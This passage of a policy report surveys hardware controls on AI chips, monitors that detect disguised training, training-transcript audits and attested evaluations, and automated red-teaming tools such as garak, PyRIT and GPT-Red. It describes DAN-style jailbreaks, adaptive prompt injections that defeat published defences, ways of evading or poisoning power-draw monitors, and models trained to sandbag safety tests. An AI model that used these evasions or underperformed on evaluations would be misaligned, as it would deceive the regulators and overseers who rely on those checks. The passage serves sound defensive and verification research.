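An operator would therefore need at least two controls to slow both phases severely. Weaker settings give smaller slowdowns. Each control needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a GPU. When Ma and Forzani applied three of the controls partway through prompt reading, the speed settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. On an A100, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds (the paper's "50ms" looks like an error).

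All these figures come from AccelSim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, with settings based on the A100. Ma and Forzani simulated the main calculations separately and added up the times to estimate the effect on three complete models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They did not test training. They expect newer chips to respond similarly, because they also rely heavily on memory, but the exact slowdowns could differ.

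They also simulated six of Nvidia's sample programs for scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. These slowed far less than the AI work. The exception was FDTD3d, a scientific program that also depends on shared memory and slowed when the team restricted it. Switching off some of the chip's processing units, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. The result is promising, but the sample is small. The approach would not help a hospital that uses a language model, because the chip cannot tell whether a hospital or a criminal is running the model.

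An 80% slowdown is also much milder than RAND's scheme, which leaves a chip at 1% of its normal speed. If the job divides easily, five chips slowed by 80% could do roughly the work of one normal chip, whereas RAND's scheme would require a hundred. Another limitation is that the chip has to receive the command to slow down. Petrie chose expiring licences because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. Ma and Forzani's controls could still be useful against smuggling if the chip applied them itself as its licence ran out.

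### Earlier locks on commercial chips

Companies have sold deliberately restricted chips for years, with mixed results. In 2021 Nvidia tried to discourage cryptocurrency miners from buying up its gaming GPUs. It changed the hardware, BIOS (the card's firmware) and driver of its GeForce RTX 3060 to halve the card's Ethereum mining speed, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* explains. Nvidia then accidentally undid the restriction by releasing a developer driver that, according to its statement to AnandTech, "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Anyone who installed the driver could mine at full speed.

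Nvidia extended the limiter to other cards, and it lasted about a year. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that fully unlocked some of the cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash later said it had unlocked every card in the series, either fully or to 90% of its mining speed.

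Nvidia's limiter had to detect mining without restricting games, which is harder than checking a licence. Petrie's firmware design only has to turn the whole chip on or off, but it would be just as vulnerable to a mistake like the one with the driver. If a chipmaker signed and released one firmware version without a working check, owners could keep using it on any chip whose minimum version number was still low enough to accept it.

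RAND cited Intel On Demand as a commercially viable precedent for licensing. Intel sold server processors with some features locked, and customers could unlock them with a single payment or pay by use. Many objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought. Intel archived the project's public code on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed most of the documentation from its website. *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, in Tom's Hardware, concluded that Intel had abandoned the scheme. The sources don't report that anyone broke the lock, so the scheme seems to have failed commercially rather than technically. Intel locked only extras, such as circuits that speed up data analysis, so a customer without a licence still had a working server.

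AI chip buyers have even less reason to want a lock that can stop the whole chip. As an incentive, governments could exempt exported chips from new restrictions if the chips had an agreed set of security features, as a later CNAS report (2024) suggested. Petrie's similar proposal would let chipmakers sell to customers they would otherwise have to refuse.

Game consoles are the most encouraging precedent. Their makers have to stop owners from running unapproved software on machines they keep at home. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, withstood attacks for about 12 years before the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful one in 2026. He disrupted the chip's power supply to get past the first code it runs. Microsoft cannot patch that code because it is built into the silicon. Finding the right settings took millions of attempts, and even then only about 1 in 10,000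 attempts succeeded, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. The attack requires modifying each console and does not work on the later One S and One X, TweakTown reports.

Twelve years is longer than most AI chips stay competitive, and having to spend hours attacking each machine would be a serious obstacle for someone with 10,000 chips. But a console costs a few hundred dollars, while a smuggled AI cluster may be worth hundreds of millions, so its owner could afford to spend far more on an attack. The blog struct (2024) compares licensing for AI chips to DRM, the copy protection on films and games. Copy protection can succeed commercially by delaying piracy for a few months, but a delay that short would be of little use against someone training a dangerous model.

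### Shutting down the wrong people

A switch designed to disable a criminal's chips could also disable a hospital's by accident. The licence server might fail, a cyberattack might cut off the network, or a bug in the security blocks might make them reject valid licences. This risk is separate from the fear that a foreign government would use the switch on purpose.

A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch would no longer work on criminals. The theft would not stop any chips directly, but if the regulator then withdrew the key, honest users' chips would reject new licences until they received firmware with a replacement. Petrie's embedded blocks could not accept a replacement. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, chips with those blocks would stop for good once their allowances ran out.

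Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. Requiring multiple approvals protects against theft but makes accidental shutdown more likely. If six of nine key-holders had to sign, a thief would need six keys, but the system would stop if any four holders lost their keys, went offline or refused to sign.

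Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, to give technicians time to repair a failed connection, and emergency delivery by satellite or on a physical storage device. These measures protect chips that are already running. A power cut is more dangerous for the embedded design, because every block restarts with an allowance of zero and a new random number. A hospital therefore could not keep spare licences and would have to reach the authoriser before its chips worked again. Petrie's earlier firmware design does allow spare licences, so owners could also stockpile them.

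Slowing an unlicensed chip gradually would make mistakes less harmful. If a hospital's program took one minute to analyse a scan at full speed, it would take two minutes at half speed and 100 minutes at RAND's 1%. A chip could run at half speed for its first week without a licence, giving staff time to notice and fix the problem. A smuggler would get the same extra week, but would gain little from it because training a large model takes months.

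The regulator could also give small users longer licences, since a hospital with 20 chips is not going to train a leading model. That would remove much of the danger to hospitals, but smugglers already buy chips through shell companies and could split a large order among many apparently small customers.

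## Verifying what chips are computing

A regulator that licenses a chip does not learn how the owner uses it. An approved company could train a larger model than the rules allow, or run one the rules forbid. The simplest check would be to read the company's code and data, but those are trade secrets. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that reveal less. The least intrusive needs only a power meter, while the most intrusive would seal a second processor in with every AI chip to read everything that goes in or out.

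### Telling training from other work

Workload classification infers what a chip is doing from its power draw, memory use and network traffic. It relies on differences between workloads, such as training a model and using it to answer questions. During training, the chip runs text forward through the model, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Answering a question takes only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a passage takes about three times as much work as reading it. Cloud companies already collect enough data for billing to classify workloads roughly, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They could also ask customers to declare their work and compare the declarations with the data.

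*Governing Through the Cloud* and Ansari both cite a result of 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022). The study used records from a research cluster at MIT, which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. The dataset covers 3,430 jobs on Nvidia V100 chips, with seven readings per GPU, including temperature, memory use and power. Many jobs used several GPUs, so there were 19,481 records. Weiss and colleagues cut each record into equal stretches, calculated the average or the spread of the readings in each, and trained standard classifiers on the results.

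Every job in the dataset ran a neural network, and the classifiers learned to tell which of 26 variants, in ten families, a job was running. Ansari describes this as identifying AI training, but the classifiers never had to distinguish training from other kinds of computing, such as weather forecasting. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have split the data by GPU rather than by job, so records of one job could end up in both the training and the test data, which may have raised the score.

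None of those users was trying to hide anything. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against people who disguise their work. Several researchers have since done so.

### Tests against disguised training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia GPUs, during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then retrained their classifier to recognise them. In the last round, they designed the disguises with access to the classifier itself, and it missed 94% of the training that used the best disguise. Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide, partly because the traffic between the chips revealed it.

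The operator's own software reads the counters and could report false numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a coil around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. The coil senses changes in the current, and an inspector could own it. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, then 680 more of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

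A classifier of this kind has to recognize training even in disguises that nobody has thought of yet. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar coil but instead trained the monitor only on the work that the operator had declared, so that it flags everything else. It raises an alarm when three of five successive readings don't match the declared work. On the test day it detected all 188 periods of hidden training, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

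Clamping a coil to every GPU in a large data centre would take a lot of work, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole site. A large training run alternates about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results between chips, which takes less. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the paper's program tracks it with a method borrowed from sonar. The meter needs only two readings a second.

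| Monitor | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine GPU models | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43–87% caught |
| Coil on the power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% caught; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Coil, compared with declared work (Kimpson) | One H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of readings flagged |
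| One meter for the site (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulation | At least 96% of training detected | As little as 27% of five-minute readings flagged, but at least 87% of runs caught within a day |

These results suggest that the inspector has the advantage, mainly because hiding a training run takes much more computing. In small-scale training, the disguise that worked best against the site meter needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A developer who used it for a large secret run might need two to almost four times as many chips, or as much time.

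But the evidence is limited. Two of the experiments used a single GPU, and Kimpson's ran only a small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson also didn't test the disguise that had worked best against the earlier classifiers. False alarms could also be a problem, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. If it judged each GPU every 30 seconds, a GPU that never trained anything would produce about 88 false flags a day, so an inspector would have to look for long runs of flags.

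Kimpson's monitor depends on the operator honestly recording the declared work. When the recording left out idle chips, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, which any inspector would notice. When the recording included training, the monitor failed without any visible sign. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to a calibration set of 340 was enough to hide one kind of concealed training completely. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recording and later test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

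These methods are also better at detecting undeclared work than at identifying it. A forbidden model with the same design as a permitted one would do the same calculations with different numbers, so it would probably draw almost the same current. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing consistent with a power record, without considering the type of work. An inspector needs records from inside the training run to learn which model a company trained and on what data.

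### Training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check such records without handing them to the inspector (Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind language model). It has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and computes a hash of the model weights in its memory. The chip stores the hash, and the owner keeps the weights.
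2. The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). The inspector receives only hashes of it.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript of a run that would have led to those weights.
5. The two sides replay part of the run to see whether it does.

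A chip's weights have to be recorded at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand. Each chip in a large training run holds only a slice of the model, but that slice contains millions of numbers that depend on the whole run so far. An owner would find it very hard to invent a different run that produced exactly the same slice.

Inspectors need to visit surprisingly few chips to catch a large run. If a share *u* of the owner's chips took part, and each of those has a chance *v* of having stored an incriminating hash, the number of chips to inspect for a chance *p* of catching the run is

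*s* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *uv*).

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and an owner of 100,000 H100s trains a model to twice that. Only hashes from the second half are incriminating, since the owner could have stopped at the limit. If the second half takes 30 days, it occupies about 3,860 chips, so *u* is 3.9%. With one snapshot every ten days on average, *v* is 95%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the inspectors need to check 62 chips that month. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, which used about a thirtieth of 10²⁵ operations, they would need to check about 2,000 chips a month.

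Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### How much to replay

Replaying a whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier replays a sample. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, the scientist divides the run into segments, saves the weights at the start and end of each, and publishes a hash that commits to all the saved weights. A random draw selects the segments to replay only after the hash is published, so the scientist cannot prepare just those. For each selected segment, the verifier starts from the saved weights, repeats the training steps on the same data, and measures how far the result is from the end weights the scientist recorded.

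If *f* of *N* segments are false, the chance that a sample of *k* misses them all is

(*N* − *f*)/*N* × (*N* − *f* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × …, with *k* factors.

For a run of 1,000 segments, the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

| Segments replayed | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 50 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 40% | 93% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 99.6% |
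| 300 | 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Replaying 100 segments takes a tenth of the original computing, which is enough to catch an owner who lied about the training data throughout. But an owner who falsified a single segment would escape nine times out of ten, and one false segment can matter a lot because it could join the beginning of one run to the end of another. To prevent this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends running tests that need little computing on every segment, such as checking that the weights never change abruptly. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a related safeguard, in which the verifier checks that the recorded state after each update matches the state before the next one, and replays only a sample of the updates.

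Even an honest replay doesn't match the original run exactly. According to *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, developers find it hard to make optimised training software repeat a run bit for bit, and forcing it to can make training more expensive. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, which leaves a little room for cheating. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a replay by proving the developer's claim mathematically without revealing anything else, but it still takes too much computation for large models.

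Storing the checkpoints also takes a lot of space. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 2 petabytes, plus space for the other data needed to resume training. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by drawing the sample after each pass through the training data, so the scientist can delete the rest.

Whoever runs the replay also sees the model and the data, so Shavit suggests using a computing cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes that the owner send the transcript to a mutually trusted data centre, which could check practically any property of the run. The same report estimates that logging weights on chips is one to five years away. Ansari judges that the whole approach still needs research.

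Shavit saw no simple way for firmware to distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from the scheme, and an owner could train on them. The classifiers of 2026 might help by flagging exempt chips whose workloads look like training.

### Testing a secret model

A transcript shows how a company made a model, but a regulator may care more about what the model can do. An attested evaluation would let the regulator find out without receiving the weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such evaluations among the uses of secure hardware.

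Suppose a regulator has secret questions that measure hacking skill, and a developer has a secret model. They first agree on a small program that runs the test and returns only the score. A server starts the program in a trusted execution environment and uses remote attestation to prove that it is running only that program. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, the regulator sends the encrypted questions, and each releases its key only to that program. The program computes a hash of the weights, runs the model on the questions, and signs a statement that the model with this hash got this score.

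Returning only the score matters because a test written to steal the model's weights could otherwise include them in its output. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, while full answers could leak far more.

Nvidia's Blackwell servers have enough memory for such tests on all but the biggest models. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes, which in principle is enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. The protection slows the server only modestly, so an attested test need not take much longer than an ordinary one.

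A bigger problem is that a developer running the test on its own server would have the physical access needed for an attack like TEE.fail, and could forge a good score. The test would be more convincing if the server were in a neutral building, with both sides watching the hardware.

The hash ties the score to one exact set of weights. To check that customers are using the model that passed, the regulator would need the serving machines to attest to the same hash. This works well for a list of permitted models but badly for a list of forbidden ones, because changing a single weight gives a model a new hash without changing its abilities.

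A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test and well everywhere else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls protection against this "a very difficult open problem". Replaying the training might reveal the deception, but this would be hard to do without also revealing the developer's methods.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

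Petrie and colleagues' own proposal, flexHEG, goes furthest. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their report, and the idea came from David Dalrymple, a co-author. The AI chip and all its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read, encrypt or block it, or sign statements about it.

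The guarantee processor has access to more information than any human inspector would, but outsiders could learn very little from it. Processors on thousands of chips could add up their counts and sign a single statement that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing the actual number. They would send nothing without the owner's knowledge, and they could work in a data centre with no outside connection.

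The processor could also enforce rules. It might cap the computing that goes into one model, require a licence for big jobs, or block use far from an approved location. It could test a model regularly during training and stop the run if the score passed a limit. It could encrypt a finished model's weights so that they could be decrypted only on certain other flexHEG chips with agreed safeguards switched on. Each rule is a piece of firmware, so governments could decide on the rules after the chips are made.

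Whoever controls a chip's firmware controls the chip. This could be the owner, or a group of states in which a set number must sign each update. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggested that chips should stop working unless they receive an update about every three months. It acknowledged that this could force owners to accept ever stricter rules. As a safeguard, a chip could always go back to a basic version that limits only how many chips can work together.

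If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs statements, so the chip could no longer prove anything. In the 2024 design, the circuit would also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses across it, but the 2025 report made this optional. The circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

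Destroying the chip is the stronger deterrent, because otherwise a thief would still have a working accelerator with no restrictions on its use. It also makes false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 chips a year.

Some of the parts exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open-source designs for a root of trust. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend them for the guarantee processor because anyone can audit them. They can handle keys, signatures and secure boot, but reading all the traffic of a fast AI chip is much more demanding, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much it would slow the chip.

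In August 2024 the team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security, and strong physical protection could take several years. In April 2026 Ansari again rated the idea as needing research and development. The enclosure is the hardest part because it must withstand a state that can take apart as many chips as it likes.

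A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose and protect than the thousands of scattered security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design, but an attacker has to defeat only one component on each chip.

### The problem of purpose

Even a perfect guarantee processor could not determine its owner's intent. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to predict how mutations help a virus escape the immune system. A vaccine maker wants those predictions to stay ahead of the virus, but someone building a weapon could want them too. The power draw, the transcript and the test score might be identical in both cases. Shavit observed that, for training in general, beneficial and criminal models need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

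Regulators can partly address this problem with rules about things they can measure. Shavit's examples include the total amount of computing used, whether the training text contains code for exploiting software flaws, and how well the model does on a test of dangerous skills. Such rules apply to models that could do harm, whatever their makers intend. They would also stop the vaccine maker unless the regulator made an exception based on who the laboratory was and whether the regulator believed it. Cloud companies can check a customer's identity and ask what the computing is for, but the customer can lie about the purpose.

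Verification becomes harder once the model is trained. A drug company could declare its training honestly, pass every test and run exactly the model it registered, and an employee could still use that model to look for poisons. The hash and the kind of computation would be the same as in legitimate use. A flexHEG chip could at most confirm that the agreed safeguards were running alongside the model, and those safeguards would have to recognise the employee's request.

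## Tools for testing models and the software around them

A guarantee processor could confirm that a model's safeguards are running, but not that they work. Developers test whether the safeguards work by attacking their own systems, which is called red teaming. They mainly try jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or email that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

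Testers used to write all these attacks by hand. Free software now does much of the work that Brundage and colleagues wanted to automate in 2018. It generates attacks, sends them to the model or agent, scores the replies and reports which weaknesses recur.

### One scan with garak

Nvidia maintains garak, an open-source scanner. It has three main parts, according to *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (2025): generators, which connect it to a model, probes, which supply the attacks, and detectors, which score the replies. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used it to compare six models, in a scan that went roughly like this:

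1. The tester chooses a model, and garak connects to it.
2. The tester chooses probes, in this case 35 of them in seven categories. Some use versions of "DAN", a well-known prompt that tells the model to play a character without rules. Others try to make the model output hidden control codes that could hijack the terminal window displaying its answer.
3. The scanner tries each probe three times, because a model can refuse once and comply the next time. That makes 105 samples per model.
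4. A detector checks each reply. Some detectors look for keywords, and others are trained models.
5. The scanner calculates how often each kind of attack succeeded, shows the results on a web page and saves the replies so that a person can read them.

The tester can then fix the weakness and run the same scan again. Nvidia says it uses garak as a "highest-priority assessment" before releasing a model. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Nvidia 0% for open-ended testing by outsiders, because garak scans for known types of weakness and the assessors wanted experts to look for new ones.

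Microsoft's PyRIT can also hold a conversation with the model. It can start with a harmless question and escalate, or have a second model write several versions of a request and keep developing the most promising. Users have to choose and combine these methods in code. The security company Dreadnode built an agent that does this from a plain-language instruction. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) report in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that about 85% of the agent's attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded, without any human-written code. They say the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. Llama Scout is an open-weight model from 2025, so this result is better evidence of how much labour the agent saves than of how well current models resist attacks.

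### Tools against human testers

Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On some challenges, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation. The comparison probably overstates what automation adds, because people who can write attack scripts may be more skilled, and their scripts made many more attempts.

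*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, compared automated and human attacks more directly. The researchers wrote a program that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise failed prompt injections, and held a competition with more than 500 participants. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, who collectively made many independent attempts at each scenario while the program made one. Only three people attempted all 29. One of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. The top seven competitors shared $14,600 in prizes, and each challenge carried a further $200 for the shortest successful attack.

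By July 2026, OpenAI had trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the models it attacked earned one when they resisted and finished their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. On scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, it found more working attacks than the human competitors had. It also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

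Training GPT-Red used about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, an amount few companies or government testers could afford. GPT-Red also had advantages that an ordinary customer may lack, such as frequent access to the probabilities that the target assigned to each token.

Cheaper methods also work on agents. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026), the agent under attack explained why an attempt had failed, and a separate model wrote the next one. This succeeded in 63.2% of tests, which covered telecoms, customer records, office work and programming. When the researchers removed the target's reasoning from the explanation, the success rate fell by between 6% and 17%. Hiding a model's reasoning from customers may therefore make attacks slightly harder, and the developer's own testers can still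 use that reasoning.

### Why a clean scan proves little

A scanner with a fixed list of prompts doesn't learn from the replies. An attacker does, and can keep trying. On Crucible, only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, independently of the others, three attempts would all fail with probability

(1 − 0.0197)³ ≈ 94%,

so a scan with three samples would usually find nothing. Someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

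1 − (1 − 0.0197)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

Real attackers can do better than this because they adapt. Nasr and colleagues compared a fixed, standard injection with their search program. The table shows some results for two models, without a defence and with each of two defences. PIGuard is a filter trained to recognise injections. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions.

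| Defence | Model | Fixed attack succeeded | Search program succeeded | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

GPT-5 Mini would have passed the fixed test with no defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

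Limiting queries would slow such an attacker but might not be enough. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also considers attackers who refine a malicious web page against one agent and then use it on another they have never queried.

Developers often train a model on the attacks that a scan finds, but the model may then resist only those attacks. On a fixed test, attackers had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. The search program raised that rate to 96%. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training on attacks gave meaningful protection only when developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate new attacks while training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 is the company's most robust model against injections so far, but Wallace and colleagues call robustness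 "far from solved".

A test result is difficult to interpret unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. A regulator would want to know how many queries the testers made, whether they knew how the defence worked and whether they could change their attacks after a failure. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system, since a real attacker may learn about those defences.

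### When the grader is wrong

People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so most tools use another model to decide which ones are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such graders' judgments with people's. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 replies that one grader had marked as harmful. The labelers judged only 1,437 (22%) harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies).

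Four other graders did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. They probably do better in ordinary use, because the subset contained only replies that one grader had already flagged as harmful, many of them wrongly. For the same reason, the study could not measure how often harmful replies go undetected.

False alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 is

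1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A test that counts one flagged reply as a success would then usually record a break-in where none had happened. The study includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. In one comparison, this attack seemed to be the best, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

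Using several graders doesn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. It helps more to collect several flagged replies for each request and have people check a sample. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. They also found that one of their automated attackers had inflated its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to repeat it.

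Actions are easier to grade than text because a program can check whether an agent deleted a file or sent an email. But the automatic checks in Nasr and colleagues' competition sometimes failed, and human judges had to rule on appeals.

Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare, a problem that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines. Mulla and colleagues calculated their 69.5% success rate by counting a challenge as solved if the user ever succeeded. The success rate per attempt on the same website was about 2%.

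### Bugs in ordinary code

An attacker may be able to break into an AI service without tricking the model, through a bug in its web servers, drivers or programs that read customers' files. The chip protections also rely partly on software, such as the code that checks firmware signatures and licences.

The standard automated test for ordinary software is fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and checking for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source software. Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors, such as writing past the end of a storage area, because they often cause a crash. These errors can also let an attacker take control.

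It works badly for logic bugs, in which the program runs smoothly but breaks one of its own rules. For example, a licence check that accepted the same licence twice wouldn't crash. Language models can look for such bugs by reading the code and working out what it should do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of doing this and found that the simplest worked best.

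Models have also become good at finding bugs in heavily tested programs. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

### What a proof covers

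Testing can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none. Ten bytes of input can take 2⁸⁰ different values, about 10²⁴, so nobody can try them all. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to cover every case at once. The proof establishes a statement of the form

for every input *x* in the set *X*, running program *p* on *x* satisfies property *P*.

A proof can show that a program never crashes, or that it never accepts an unsigned file. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are a good task for language models because the checker rejects any false step a model invents, and the model has to try again.

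Until recently, people had to write most of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). Claude started from existing OSS-Fuzz tests, which run part of a library on many inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a statement that no input would make that code crash, then proved the statement for the compiled program. The proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, according to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test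 Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The proofs total about 180 million lines, too many for a person to read, but only the checker needs to process them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

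The comparison with seL4 shows how much cheaper proofs have become, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires. Most of the new proofs only rule out crashes and memory errors, so a library could pass and still give wrong answers. However, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard.

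A proof also depends on its description of the machine. Anthropic and Theorem used a model of a RISC-V processor, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips. The security company Zellic has started work on proofs for x86, as Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. This is harder because x86 has a more complex instruction set and its usual software library contains highly optimised code. One routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 316 instructions on x86, compared with 14 in the RISC-V version. Zellic's first proof covers a complete run of one program, but it holds only on one specific processor and only if nothing outside interferes.

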